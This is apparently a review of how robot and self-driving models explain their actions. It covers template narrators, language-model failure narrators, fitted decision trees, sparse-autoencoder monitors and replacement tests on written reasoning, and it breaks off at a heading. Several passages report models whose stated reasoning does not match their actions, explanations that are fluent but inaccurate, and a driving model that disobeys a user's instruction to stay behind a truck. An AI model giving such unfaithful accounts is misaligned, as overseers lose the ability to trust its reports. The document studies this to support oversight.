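People usually ask a robot "why did you do that?" after it has acted. The narrator, the program that composes the answer, can explain the action correctly if it has a record that contains the cause. Systems that explain actions afterwards differ mainly in what they record and how freely the narrator puts the record into words.

### Templates filled from the robot's plan

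Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, had a mobile robot at Carnegie Mellon University describe its trips through three connected buildings. Its route planner outputs a start, a finish and the turning points between them, on a map that lists rooms, corridors, lifts and bridges. The narrator then works in five steps:

1. It looks up the place name for each point on the route.
2. It keeps the part the listener cares about, such as one floor.
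3. It divides that part into segments, more of them for a listener who wants detail.
4. It fills in a handwritten sentence for each segment, such as "I went through the [ ] corridor".
5. It joins the sentences with "then".

The robot can describe every corridor to a researcher, but it might tell someone walking with it only "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

Each name and number in these explanations comes from a particular entry in the plan or the map. If the robot names the wrong corridor, an engineer can look up the entry it came from and find the error. The program chooses only the verbs at random, for variety.

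However, the same method narrates both planned and completed routes. If the narrator used the plan, a robot that stopped at the lift could still say that it had passed a kitchen further along the route. Rosenthal and colleagues tested the method on 24 route plans by counting the words and numbers in the output. These counts show that the narratives vary, but not that they describe the trips accurately. They also mention an office worker who wants to know why the robot was late, but their templates report only places, distances and times.

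Hayes and Shah's *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (2017) came closer to answering "why". It presents a system that describes a robot's policy and answers targeted questions about it, for controllers ranging from handwritten conditional logic to deep reinforcement learning. If a handwritten rule makes the robot wait when a belt is blocked, an explanation can give the condition that the program checked. A deep network has no such rule, so the same explanation would only describe a pattern in its behaviour.

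A language model can make such answers more natural, but it may also make them less accurate. Feustel, Rach and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Reliability of Large Language Model-Generated Explanations in Dialogue-Based XAI*, compared template answers about loan and diabetes predictions with answers from an OpenAI model. Their 20 raters found the model's answers more coherent, plausible and useful. Experts rated them less factually accurate than the template answers, while laypeople rated them more accurate. This difference is only suggestive, because even the most consistent raters in each group barely agreed about accuracy.

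### Language models that summarise the sensor record

Liu, Bahety and Song (2023), in *REFLECT*, built a narrator for failed runs. It used GPT-4, which is now old, but its steps are easy to follow:

1. An object detector and a depth camera locate the objects, and handwritten rules turn their positions into relations. For example, a cup counts as inside a box if over half of its measured points lie within the box. Another program matches sounds to a fixed list of labels.
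2. The system writes a line of text whenever the scene changes, a sound starts or stops, or the robot finishes a step.
3. GPT-4 reads the lines from the end of each step and judges whether the step succeeded.
4. If a step failed, GPT-4 receives all the lines up to that point and explains the cause. If every step succeeded but the task still failed, it looks for a mistake in the plan.

In one run, a robot meant to boil water tried to put a pot on the stove at 00:44, but its gripper was empty. The record had the sound label "something drops" at 00:36, and GPT-4 explained that the robot had dropped the pot on the way. Unlike the planner that had to guess why it had missed the can, GPT-4 had evidence of the cause, which a reader can check in the record.

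| Explanations that judges found correct and informative | Failed movements | Faulty plans |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 88.4% | 84.2% |
| Real arm | 68.8% | 78.6% |
| Real arm, without sound | 50.0% | 78.6% |

The explanations also helped the robot recover in simulation, where a planner fixed 79.1% of the failed movements with the explanation and 41.9% without it.

The simulated results somewhat overstate the narrator's performance, because it received perfect information about the objects. In the tests on the real arm, a person controlled the robot remotely and acted out the failures. No policy was running, so these tests show how well the narrator reconstructs events, but not whether it can explain why a policy opened the robot's fingers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method is less effective for failures of low-level control.

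Later systems have improved on parts of this method. *I Can Tell What I am Doing* (2024) introduced RONAR, which picks out key events and builds its account during the run. The robot used to compare it with REFLECT had no microphone, so REFLECT lacked the sound labels that had helped it a lot on the real arm.

Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Guardian*, altered successful runs to create failures and had vision-language models write step-by-step reasoning about them. They trained a failure detector on these examples, and using it raised the success rate of a robot that plans with a language model. The researchers know what went wrong in each example because they made the alterations, but they don't know why a policy would make that mistake on its own, so the detector cannot learn to explain that from the training data.

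Even a correct explanation may not help the robot much on its next attempt. *Diagnose, Correct, and Learn from Manipulation Failures via Visual Symbols* (2025) notes that most of these systems give their feedback as text, which current vision-language-action models often fail to follow.

### A decision tree fitted to behaviour

A record of events doesn't show why a policy chose one action over another. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to explain such choices without examining the policy's internal workings. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an action, to the policy's observed behaviour. To explain an action, their system follows the tree's questions for the current situation and gives the list of answers, called the decision path, to a language model. One answer might be "room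 (2, 2) contains rubble".

The researchers tested this mainly in a simulated rescue on a grid of 20 rooms, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. They wrote the agents' policies themselves, so they could compare each explanation with the agent's real strategy. Some agents cleared rubble as soon as they found it, some explored every room first, and some followed a fixed route and ignored everything else. In the first two rows of the table, the agent's current move fits both the clear-immediately and explore-first strategies.

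| GPT-4 identified the strategy | With the decision path | With samples of behaviour | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clears rubble first | 90% | 60% | 70% |
| Explores first | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed route | 80% | 5% | 0% |

Without the path, GPT-4 tended to assume that the agent was trying to clear rubble and rescue people, as a sensible rescuer would. Providing the path corrected this assumption, but each figure in the first two rows is based on only 20 explanations.

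The path was less useful for predicting what an agent would do after completing its current goal. For agents that cleared rubble first, GPT-4 predicted that next move correctly 40% of the time when given the path and 75% when given samples of behaviour.

A domain expert also checked the explanations for invented details. These were much less common when GPT-4 was given the decision path. Giving it samples of behaviour sometimes led to more invented details than giving it neither, apparently because GPT-4 made fewer assumptions when it had less information.

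In a study with 29 participants, mostly students, people predicted an agent's next move before and after reading an explanation. They predicted significantly better with explanations based on the path than with no explanation, explanations based on samples of behaviour, or a template that listed the path. The odds of a correct prediction were between 4 and 18 times as high, depending on the comparison. Predictions did not differ significantly from those made with a human expert's explanations, but the study was too small to show that the two kinds of explanation were equally good. Participants could not reliably spot invented details.

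The template explanation was the easiest to trace, but it helped people less. In one sample the researchers gave the language model, a path with 32 conditions became an explanation that cited a single patch of rubble. Citing only one condition makes the explanation readable, but nothing in the tree shows that this condition was the one that mattered.

### The same actions on different grounds

A tree can also predict a policy's actions while relying on different information. Suppose a robot slows down whenever it carries a shiny cup. The tree has data on what each cup is made of but not on how shiny it is, so it learns that the robot slows down for glass. If 98% of the cups are either both shiny and glass or neither, the tree agrees with the policy in

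1 − P(shiny ≠ glass) = 0.98

of the runs. The narrator then says "I slowed down because the cup is glass", which is wrong every time. A shiny steel cup or a matt glass one would expose the error.

Zhang and colleagues give an explanation only when the tree and the policy choose the same action. This sensible precaution would not catch the error with the cups, where the tree and policy nearly always agree. Their trees matched the policies in 83 to 100% of actions in the rescue task, 78% in Pac-Man and 75% in a navigation game. One of their prompts describes the conditions in the path as "directly related to why the agent chose its action", but a fitted tree cannot establish that.

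The researchers acknowledge that their explanations may not represent the policy's actual decision process. They argue that an explanation need only be faithful enough to be useful, much as people predict a pet's behaviour without knowing how its brain works. That is reasonable for someone who wants to know where the robot will go next, but an engineer needs the actual cause, because retraining the robot on more glass cups would not fix its reaction to shiny ones. The trees also need structured inputs instead of camera images, so this method can't yet explain a vision-language-action model directly.

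### Notes from inside the network

Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, looked for explanations inside the policy. Their method, MIND, reads the vectors that one or more layers of a vision-language-action model compute at each step. Any single number in such a vector mixes many things together, so they trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to separate them. It rewrites a vector x as a sum of learned directions uᵢ, called features, each with a strength αᵢ:

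x̂ = b + Σ αᵢuᵢ

Here b is a constant vector. Training reduces ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ αᵢ. The first term makes the sum match the original vector, and the second keeps most strengths at zero. In OpenVLA, about 40 to 50 of the 16,384 features are active in any one vector.

The researchers listed possible names before they looked at any features. Some describe the situation, such as "bowl grasped", and others the next action, such as "gripper closing next". A feature can take a name if it passes three checks:

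- The description is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active.
- The feature is active in at least 5% of the cases where the description is true.
- The feature has been active at least 50 times.

If several names qualify, the feature gets the name whose cases it covers best. That name must then pass the same checks on runs that were not used to choose it.

During a run, a monitor compares the named features with their usual pattern in successful runs. It raises an alarm if the difference stays large for three frames, then lists the features that contributed most. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a short note from this list and a record of when each feature was active. It doesn't receive the camera images.

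In one simulated run with a black bowl, the "gripper closing" feature activated repeatedly, but no "bowl grasped" feature ever did. According to the note, the policy had "decided to close the gripper five times" without a lasting grasp. This gives an onlooker new information, because they can see an empty gripper close but not what the network computed beforehand.

The monitor detected failures better than the notes diagnosed them. The detection score below is the probability that the monitor rates a random failed run as more suspicious than a random successful one, so 0.5 is chance.

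| Policy and setting | Detection score | Failures correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.89 to 1.00 | 15 of 48 |
| π0.5, simulation | 0.991 | about a third |
| π0.5, real arm, pot and lid | 0.70 | 3 of 8 |
| π0.5, real arm, cups | 0.60 | 4 of 10 |

On the real arm, the uncertainty in the detection scores includes chance, partly because the operator stopped each failing run after about two seconds.

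For OpenVLA, 85 to 89% of the language model's answers about the grasp and the movement matched the record, but most of its diagnoses were wrong. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well, so the problem seems to lie more in the record than in the wording.

An inactive feature is especially weak evidence that the policy did not represent a concept. A feature can be named "bowl grasped" even if it is inactive in 95% of the cases where the robot holds the bowl. Several features may share a name, which reduces the chance of missing a grasp, but on the real arm a separate classifier could detect concepts in the network that had no named feature. It is therefore safer to report that no grasp feature was active than to conclude that the policy did not represent a grasp.

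Ahmed and colleagues also tested whether changing some features affects the arm. In simulation, they fixed a feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded strength and let OpenVLA continue. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%. Other features and random directions had little effect, which is strong evidence that these features can steer the arm.

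π0.5 showed the opposite result. Fixing the feature named for movement in one direction reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The feature affects the movement, but a narrator would be wrong to say that the feature had pushed the arm in the named direction.

None of these experiments tested whether a feature flagged by the monitor had caused a failure. Each of the 14 concepts was a direction of travel or a turn, so they did not include the gripper-closing feature in the note about the bowl. Researchers could test that feature directly by rerunning the attempt from the same state, holding the feature at zero until the gripper reached the bowl, and checking whether the robot succeeded.

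### A record the narrator cannot alter

All of these explanations depend on an accurate record. In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder. This device would continuously store sensor readings and relevant internal states so that investigators could work out how and why an accident happened.

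A talking robot's narrator should be able to read this record but not write to it. The sensors, planner and motor controllers would send their data straight to the recorder, which would store the robot's spoken explanations separately. An investigator could then compare the explanations with the recorded data, even if the cause given in an explanation was made up.

IEEE 7001-2021 (drafted as P7001), a standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out levels of transparency for different groups, including users and accident investigators. One level for users calls for the robot to explain what it has just done, and a higher one calls for it to answer "what would you do if...?" Answers to the hypothetical question are easier to test, because someone can set up the situation and watch what the robot does. A system that produces fluent explanations could appear to meet the lower level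 without any access to the record of the run.

Doğan, Markelius and Gunes (2026) argue in *Designing Social Robots with Ethical, User-Adaptive Explainability in the Era of Foundation Models* that explanations made up afterwards can act as "performative rationalisations" instead of holding anyone to account. In their example, a robot keeps its distance and says "I am giving you space because you seemed uncomfortable", when it has misread a neurodivergent person's behaviour. This is an argument rather than an experimental result, and it applies less to explanations that listeners can trace. If the robot's records had included its estimate of the person's discomfort and the behaviour it was based on, the person could challenge the mistake.

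If a recorder stores the policy's exact inputs and any random numbers the policy used, an engineer can run the policy again with one input changed and see whether the action changes. The recording doesn't identify causes without an experiment like this.

### One dropped cup

Suppose a robot is carrying a cup to the sink and the cup falls. The explanation the robot can justifiably give depends on the evidence available to the system that generates its explanations.

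| Evidence | Justified | Not yet justified |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's commands | "I was supposed to take the cup to the sink." | "I dropped it." |
| Scene descriptions and sounds | "The cup fell on the way to the sink." | "It slipped." |
| Finger positions as well | "My fingers opened before it fell." | "I thought I was at the sink." |
| A decision tree fitted to earlier runs | "I usually let go when I'm near a sink." | "I let go because I was near the sink." |
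| Named internal features | "A feature that usually precedes letting go came on early." | "That feature made me let go." |
| A rerun with that feature held at zero, in which the fingers stay closed | "My fingers would have stayed closed without that feature." | "The feature came on because I misjudged the distance." |

Each statement also depends on its source being accurate. If the sound program labels a slammed door as a falling cup, even a carefully worded explanation will be wrong.

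Finger positions are easy to record and would help a lot in explaining why the robot dropped the cup. If the fingers stayed closed, the cup probably slipped and the robot may need a firmer grip. If they opened before the cup fell, a firmer grip won't help, and the engineer should find out why the policy opened them.

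## Tests on robot arms that replace the written reasoning

An engineer can rerun a policy with one internal feature held at zero. A replacement test does the same with the words of a robot that writes its reasoning before it moves. The experimenter saves the observation o at some moment in a run, swaps the reasoning z for another text z′, and has the model compute its action again. The test compares

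p(a | z, o) with p(a | z′, o).

If the two are the same for every text the experimenter tries, there is no evidence that the words affect that action. Logs cannot show whether they do, as with the identical records of robots A and B.

The observation stays fixed only at that one moment. Once the arm moves differently, the next camera image differs too, so a test over a whole run measures the accumulated effect of many edits. Whole-run tests are still useful because they show whether the edits change what the robot gets done.

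### What to compare the edited text with

A different action after an edit doesn't prove that the robot responded to the meaning of the new words, since the edit may have disturbed the model in some other way. In a made-up example, a robot takes the apple in 95% of normal runs, in 35% when its reasoning is edited to name the cup, and at rates in between with control edits.

| Reasoning text | Takes the apple | Reason for the comparison |
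|---|---|---|
| Its own, generated as usual | 95% | Normal behaviour |
| Its own, copied out and put back | 90% | Effect of inserting any text |
| A paraphrase of its own | 88% | Effect of wording, with the meaning unchanged |
| None | 80% | Effect of losing the text |
| A text that names the cup | 35% | Effect of the wrong name |

Of the 60-point drop between the first and last rows, 5 points come from the insertion, 10 from losing a helpful text, and 45 from the wrong name, "cup". An experimenter who compared only those two rows would blame the word "cup" for all 60. The paraphrase causes a drop only 2 points larger than the re-inserted original does, so the robot isn't simply reacting to unfamiliar phrasing.

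An empty text is an imperfect baseline. A model trained with reasoning may act oddly without it just because the input is unlike its training data. If a policy starts from random numbers, as GR00T's motion network does, the experimenter also has to repeat some runs with nothing changed to measure how much they differ by chance.

### Turning on the cream cheese box

Researchers at the University of Melbourne ran a detailed replacement test on the model DeepThinkVLA and reported it in *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (revised October 2026). The model writes a short passage of reasoning, computes ten small movements of a simulated arm, then starts again with a new image.

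The main experiment used LIBERO-Goal, a set of ten tasks with the same table and objects, such as turning on the stove, opening a drawer or putting the bowl on the plate. The robot's view is compatible with all ten, so the robot needs language to determine which one to do.

To change the language, the researchers wrote a program that replaces the name of every object in a text with one from a fixed list of 29. The sentences stay fluent and are wrong only about the object. "Turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box", and in the reasoning, "Turn the knob on the stove" might become "Turn the knob on the cream cheese".

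The program could edit the instruction, the reasoning or neither. The researchers ran each task 60 times in each of four conditions.

| Instruction | Reasoning used for the movement | "Turn on the stove" | Average of ten tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | The robot's own | 100% | 97.3% |
| Correct | The robot's own, with objects renamed | 60% | 76.5% |
| Objects renamed | Newly written from the wrong instruction | 3.3% | 11.5% |
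| Objects renamed | What the robot writes when the instruction is correct | 90% | 59.3% |

When the instruction and the written reasoning were both intact, the robot turned on the stove every time. When the instruction named the stove but the reasoning named something else, it still turned on the stove in 60% of runs. When the instruction named the wrong object and the robot wrote its reasoning from it, the reasoning named the wrong object too, and the robot almost never touched the correct knob.

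In the last condition, the researchers first gave the model the current image and the correct instruction, saved the reasoning it wrote and threw away its movements. They then gave it the same image with the wrong instruction and the saved reasoning. Only the reasoning mentioned the stove, and the robot turned the stove on in 90% of runs.

Across the ten tasks, the correct reasoning raised success from 11.5% to 59.3%, and every task improved. The gain of 47.8 percentage points is more than half of the 85.8 points by which the wrong instruction had lowered it. Nothing in the picture favours the stove over the other nine goals, so replacing the reasoning could not have had this effect if the reasoning had only restated the picture. This is strong evidence that the text conveyed the goal to the arm.

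However, the stove task was the most favourable case. For putting the wine bottle on the rack, correct reasoning raised success only from 0% to 10%.

### A prediction that failed

Before running the last condition, the Melbourne team predicted that success would be within 5 to 15 points of normal. It was 38.0 points below normal (59.3 versus 97.3). The team reports that this result falsifies its registered hypothesis that the reasoning, not the instruction, determines which object the robot acts on.

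Some of the 38-point gap probably comes from the instruction affecting the arm directly, without going through the written reasoning. But a model may also do worse because it has two contradictory texts to work from, and the act of inserting text may also have lowered performance.

The researchers checked the insertion at only one moment, in a task from another set. Putting the robot's own text back changed its next action by up to 0.024, which isn't negligible compared with the largest position change in that action, 0.092. They also found that the inserted text included the markers around the reasoning twice instead of once. None of this can explain why the robot went back to the stove, since a duplicated marker contains no information about stoves, but it could have made the recovery or the gap larger or smaller.

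No condition paired the wrong instruction with an empty text, so the 47.8 points combine the benefit of removing a wrong text with the benefit of supplying a right one, in unknown proportions.

### Why ten tasks is a small number

The simulation is deterministic, so repeating a run from the same starting position gives the same result and does not make the averages more certain. The researchers therefore treated each task as one observation, for a total of ten.

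Ten is enough to establish that the recovery is real. If correct reasoning made no difference and each task were equally likely to go up or down, all ten would go up with probability

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024 ≈ 0.001.

The size of the recovery is much less certain, with a 95% range of 31.7 to 63.8 points. Performance fell by 38.0 points when a wrong instruction accompanied correct reasoning, and by 20.8 points when wrong reasoning accompanied a correct instruction. The team had calculated in advance that ten tasks gave them only a 39% chance of detecting the difference they expected, so they decided not to test for one and reported the two figures as a description.

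The ten tasks also share one table, one simulator and one model. Whether a robot follows the reasoning or the instruction when the two conflict evidently depends on the model. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* cites a test of another model, GraspVLA, in which the two didn't match, and the robot did what the reasoning described in 94.2% of trials and what the instruction described in none.

### When the picture already settles the task

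In earlier runs on all four of LIBERO's task suites, the Melbourne team had renamed the objects in the robot's reasoning but left the instruction correct. This lowered scores by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal (20.8 after they rebuilt their software) and by 3.2 to 6.2 points on the others. The suites differ in how much the robot needs language, beyond the picture, to tell which task to do. The third column below is a rough calculation that assumes all tasks in a suite are equally likely.

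| Suite | What language has to settle | Uncertainty left by the picture | Cost of wrong names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Which of ten goals to pursue in one scene | log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits | 19.3 points |
| Spatial | Which of two identical bowls goes on the plate | At most 1 bit | 6.2 points |
| Long | Very little, since eight scenes have one task each and one has two | 0.2 bits on average | 4.7 points |
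| Object | Which object goes in the basket, though each task has its own scene | None, if the network recognises the scene | 3.2 points |

A network trained on the Object suite could learn that a certain arrangement of groceries always means "fetch the ketchup" and largely ignore both the instruction and the written reasoning. This shortcut doesn't exist on LIBERO-Goal, so training has to make the arm respond to language, which the network gets only from those two texts. That fits the earlier argument that training makes a robot depend on its words only where it can't do without them.

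Four suites are too few to confirm the explanation, though. The researchers had planned to correlate the drop in performance with a measure of visual ambiguity across all forty tasks. They dropped the plan before computing anything because the measure did not vary within three of the suites, so the correlation would have compared only about four cases.

The effect also varied within LIBERO-Goal. Wrong names lowered success by 40 points on the stove task but did not lower it when the robot had to put the bowl on top of the cabinet, where success went from 96.7% to 98.3%.

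### The same model with no text at all

Two other groups ran the control that the Melbourne study lacks. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) replaced DeepThinkVLA's reasoning with an empty text across LIBERO and left the instruction correct. The robot succeeded 92.7% of the time with the empty text and 93.0% with its reasoning. With noise added to the camera images, it succeeded 91.2% of the time with the empty text and 92.7% with its reasoning. In both cases, the two rates are too close to tell apart.

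*When Reasoning Helps Action*, a Stanford study from October 2026, tried a wider range of texts on the same 100 simulated runs. Some edits reversed one kind of statement, for example by changing "grasp" to "release", and left the rest of the reasoning unchanged.

| Reasoning text | Success | Gripper command differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's own | 86% | – |
| Correct reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
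| Wrong about what the gripper holds | 87% | 26.7% |
| Wrong object | 87% | 25.8% |
| Wrong location | 88% | 24.2% |
| Wrong action | 91% | 18.8% |
| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| None | 91% | 18.6% |

The differences in success rate could all be due to chance, though with 100 runs the study could have missed an effect of up to about 10 points. The gripper column shows that the text had some effect. But telling the robot to release when it should grasp changed its gripper commands less often than gibberish did, and changed how closely the gripper approached the object by only a tenth of a millimetre. Part of the disagreement may also be drift, because the comparison is with a separate run and a small early difference can shift when the fingers close.

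The Stanford researchers also compared the robot's stated intentions with how its fingers moved. Most passages announced a grasp or a release. In the movements that followed, the fingers moved as announced 9.0% of the time, moved the opposite way 14.9% of the time and moved no more than two millimetres the rest of the time. The cases with little movement are hard to interpret, because a robot may write "release it in the bowl" well before it reaches the bowl. The opposite movements are more worrying. After the robot announced a release, its fingers closed nearly three times as often as they opened.

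Making the reasoning more accurate didn't help either. As DeepThinkVLA wrote its reasoning, a second model steered it towards accurate statements. This raised the accuracy of its claims about what the gripper held from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 runs went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The outcome changed in 145 runs, with 68 failures becoming successes and 77 successes becoming failures.

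These results can be reconciled with the Melbourne study's, because a robot may be able to take its goal from its written reasoning without normally needing to. In both of the other studies, the instruction was always correct, so a robot could ignore its reasoning and still get the goal from the instruction. The large recovery in the Melbourne study came from runs in which the instruction was wrong and only the reasoning gave the right goal.

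Wrong object names lowered scores by about 8 points in the Melbourne runs, averaged over the four suites, but in the Stanford runs scores rose by 1 point, with an uncertainty range from a loss of 5 to a gain of 7. The Stanford group tested the model on LIBERO-Plus, which varies the textures, lighting and clutter, and their edits left some passages unchanged. Either difference could explain the discrepancy. Rerunning the Melbourne conditions with an empty-text condition added would probably settle more than further argument about the existing numbers.

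Yin and colleagues also tested a version of DeepThinkVLA that never had any reasoning, in training or afterwards. Its success rate on LIBERO was 93.8%, compared with 97.0% for the full model. The reasoning therefore seems to have helped the model learn, even though the finished robot does about as well when its reasoning is replaced with a blank.

### A person corrects the robot

The correction experiment by Zawalski and colleagues is also a replacement test, in which a person supplied the content of the new text. The corrections raised success on their hardest tasks from 32% to 80%. Unlike the simulated tests, this one used a physical arm, and the edits were meant to improve the robot's performance, which is what a user would care about.

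This test lacks most of the controls. The robot kept each corrected text for five steps, so a steadier plan might have helped by itself, and nobody re-inserted the robot's own text for five steps to check. Later results make that explanation less likely. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested a version of the same kind of model that refreshes its high-level reasoning only every fifth step. The model's success rate fell from 70.3% to 66.5% in simulation and from 64.0% to 47.8% on a real arm.

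Unlike the robot, the person also knew that it was making a mistake and what the mistake was. The gain measures how much that knowledge helps when the person supplies it through the reasoning text. It is good evidence that people can use the text to correct this robot, but much weaker evidence about the reasoning the robot wrote in the 68% of uncorrected attempts that failed. Some of that reasoning may have caused the failure, and some may have described a sound plan that the arm didn't follow.

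### Stopping the robot halfway through its reasoning

Duan and colleagues mainly wanted speed. They noticed that the plan in such a robot's reasoning changes by only 8.4% from one step to the next, so they reused the old text and generated the parts in parallel. To check that the reasoning still mattered, they adapted a test used on text-only models, in which the experimenter cuts the reasoning short.

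Suppose the full reasoning has N parts, such as the plan, the subtask and the positions of visible objects, and leads to the action A. The researchers forced the model to act after only the first i parts, which gave an action Aᵢ, and computed

AFᵢ = ‖Aᵢ − A‖₁.

The double bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions' components. If the full reasoning moves the hand 0.5 units left and 0.1 down, while the plan alone moves it 0.2 left and 0.1 down, the score after the plan is 0.3 + 0 = 0.3. The researchers call this measure action faithfulness and interpret a high score as a sign that the action depends on the parts of the reasoning still to come.

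By this measure, the faster model depended on most parts of its reasoning about as much as the original did. A second version, which moves without waiting for the new text to finish, generally scored lower on this measure. It took 0.7 seconds per step, compared with 5.0 for the original, and succeeded more often (77.5% compared with 70.3%). Its text can lag behind the arm, so it may describe where the objects were a moment ago.

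The measure's name overstates what it measures. A large score means that the action changed, but not necessarily because of what the missing text would have said. The model may be responding to the break itself, since a passage that stops in the middle is an unusual input.

One result gives this some support. The scores were notably low when the model had written no reasoning, which means its action without text was fairly close to its action with the full text. Duan and colleagues suggest that this is because they started from OpenVLA, a model that acts without reasoning. If so, the robot could still go directly from picture to movement, and much of the time its reasoning only slightly changed what it would have done anyway.

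### Text that steers is not a full account

Editing the reasoning tests whether it can influence the arm. To test whether the reasoning leaves anything out, an experimenter has to keep it the same and change something else. The Melbourne conditions happen to include such a comparison, in the first and last rows of the table. The robot had correct reasoning in both, and only the instruction and the method of insertion differed. Success was 97.3% in one and 59.3% in the other, though it should have been about the same if the reasoning had contained everything that determined the goal.

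The runs with renamed objects in the reasoning support the same conclusion. The robot completed its assigned task in 76.5% of them, even though its reasoning contained the names of other objects. It must have taken the goal directly from the instruction, a step that never appears in its reasoning.

The Melbourne team recorded five of these runs for the stove task. The robot succeeded in the three where its reasoning named a basket, a moka pot or milk, none of which was on the table. In the other two, the reasoning named the cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for it and failed the task. Five runs are weak evidence, but they suggest that the robot follows its reasoning when it can find the object named there and otherwise follows the instruction. If so, the line "Turn the knob on the stove" might cause the movement in one run and have no effect in the next, and the log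 would look the same.

The most effective edits also changed names rather than reasons. The Melbourne researchers shuffled the sentences, reversed the direction words, added padding and renamed the objects, and renaming did the most damage. The Stanford paper summarises the Melbourne findings as showing a model that is sensitive to object references but not to the order of the steps, spatial terms or whether the text is coherent. Such a robot uses its reasoning more as a label for the target than as an argument. None of these experiments changed only the stated reason for an action, which is what a person who asks "why?" wants to hear.

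## Tests on self-driving models, where agreement and cause come apart

Most of the robot-arm tests measured whether the arm succeeded, which can miss the effect of an edited sentence if the arm still reaches the bowl by another route. Driving models allow a finer measurement because they write a reason and then output a path. An experimenter can change the reason, recompute the path and measure the difference in metres without moving a car. According to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*, the Alpamayo models output a path of 64 points. In Alpamayo 1.5, these points cover the next 6.4 seconds.

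Anyone can download several of these models, and the studies below used them without retraining, whereas Song and colleagues trained most of the DriveMind models themselves. Most of the studies use Alpamayo 1.5, which NVIDIA released in March 2026 after a final stage of reinforcement learning (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA now also offers a larger model, Alpamayo 2 Super, with 34 billion parameters.

### How words and path can agree without a causal link

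An agreement test compares the manoeuvre in the text with the one in the path and counts the matches. In a made-up example, a car approaches 100 traffic lights, half of them red, and its camera network identifies every colour correctly. One part of the model turns the colour into a sentence, and another part, which never receives the sentence, turns the colour into a path.

| Run | Light | Sentence | Path |
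|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Red | "Stop for the red light" | Stops |
| Normal | Green | "Continue, the light is green" | Continues |
| Sentence swapped | Red | "Continue, the light is green" | Stops |
| Sentence swapped | Green | "Stop for the red light" | Continues |

In normal runs, the words match the path at all 100 lights because the colour determines both. After the swap they match at none, yet the car drives exactly as before, so the words have no effect on its driving. This could not be seen from the normal runs alone.

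Routine driving also inflates agreement between a model's text and its path. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (Wagner, Taş and colleagues, 2026) notes that driving straight and ordinary turns make up about 90% of the manoeuvres in nuScenes, a widely used dataset. If a model's text describes routine driving in 90% of scenes and its path is routine in 90%, the two agree in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of scenes even with no connection between them.

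By contrast, a strict scoring rule can make agreement look lower. Wagner and colleagues collected 1,000 unusual scenes, such as road closures and accidents, and compared four steering and acceleration actions in each text with the path. On their test scenes, 61% of Alpamayo 1.5's stated actions matched on average, but all four matched in only 16% of scenes. If the actions matched independently, all four would match in about 14% of scenes (0.61⁴), so the two figures describe roughly the same degree of agreement.

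Low agreement doesn't rule out a causal link either. If writing "slow down" always reduces a car's speed by 3 metres per second, but the scoring rule only counts drops of at least 5 as agreement, the score will be zero even though the words affect the speed.

Whether a model's text agrees with its driving is also separate from whether it obeys instructions. In *Language2Drive* (2026), a user told Alpamayo 1.5 to stay behind a slow truck. The model disobeyed and passed the truck, but its text matched its motion, since it wrote that it was completing a pass. In another scene, it kept its lane as required while its text described a lane change.

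### The 300 outputs of Alpamayo-R1

In *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026) tested Alpamayo-R1, an earlier model with the same basic design. They ran it three times on each of 100 real driving clips, searched the texts for keywords and applied numerical rules to the paths. The mean consistency between reasoning and action was 48.3%. When the reasoning text included a plan to stop, the path continued in 37.9% of cases.

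Their rule for "stop" requires a speed below 0.5 metres per second at the end of the path, which is too strict for a path of 6.4 seconds. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second is going to stop at a line 80 metres ahead. If it brakes evenly, it needs a deceleration of

15² / (2 × 80) ≈ 1.4 metres per second squared,

and takes almost 11 seconds to stop. At the end of the predicted path it is still moving at 6 metres per second. The rule counts this as a failure, although the car is doing what the model wrote. Some of the 37.9% may be real contradictions, but the count cannot separate them from cars that were still braking.

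The 48.3% average is harder to interpret. Mayumu and colleagues report agreement of 62.1% for stopping, 69.0% for slowing down, and 100% for both keeping the lane and nudging (moving slightly to one side). All four rates are above 48.3%, so other scores must have lowered the average, but the paper does not explain how those scores were calculated.

The perfect score for nudging is also doubtful. The published rules cover stopping, slowing and turning, but not nudging. Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's path ended on the stated side in only 59 of 121 scenes. A keyword search for "nudge" that didn't check for "left" or "right" could give outputs like these a perfect score.

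Mayumu and colleagues also propose a formal criterion. With R for the reasoning, T for the trajectory and X for the input, they define a perfectly faithful model as one for which

I(R; T | X) ≈ 0.

This criterion requires that the reasoning give no further information about the path to someone who knows the scene. A model that ignores its own words satisfies it perfectly. A model that picks its words partly at random and then follows them fails, because its words help predict the path. The criterion would therefore favour robot B, which took the apple whatever it wrote. The 48.3% was calculated without this criterion.

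### Inserted sentences in a simulator

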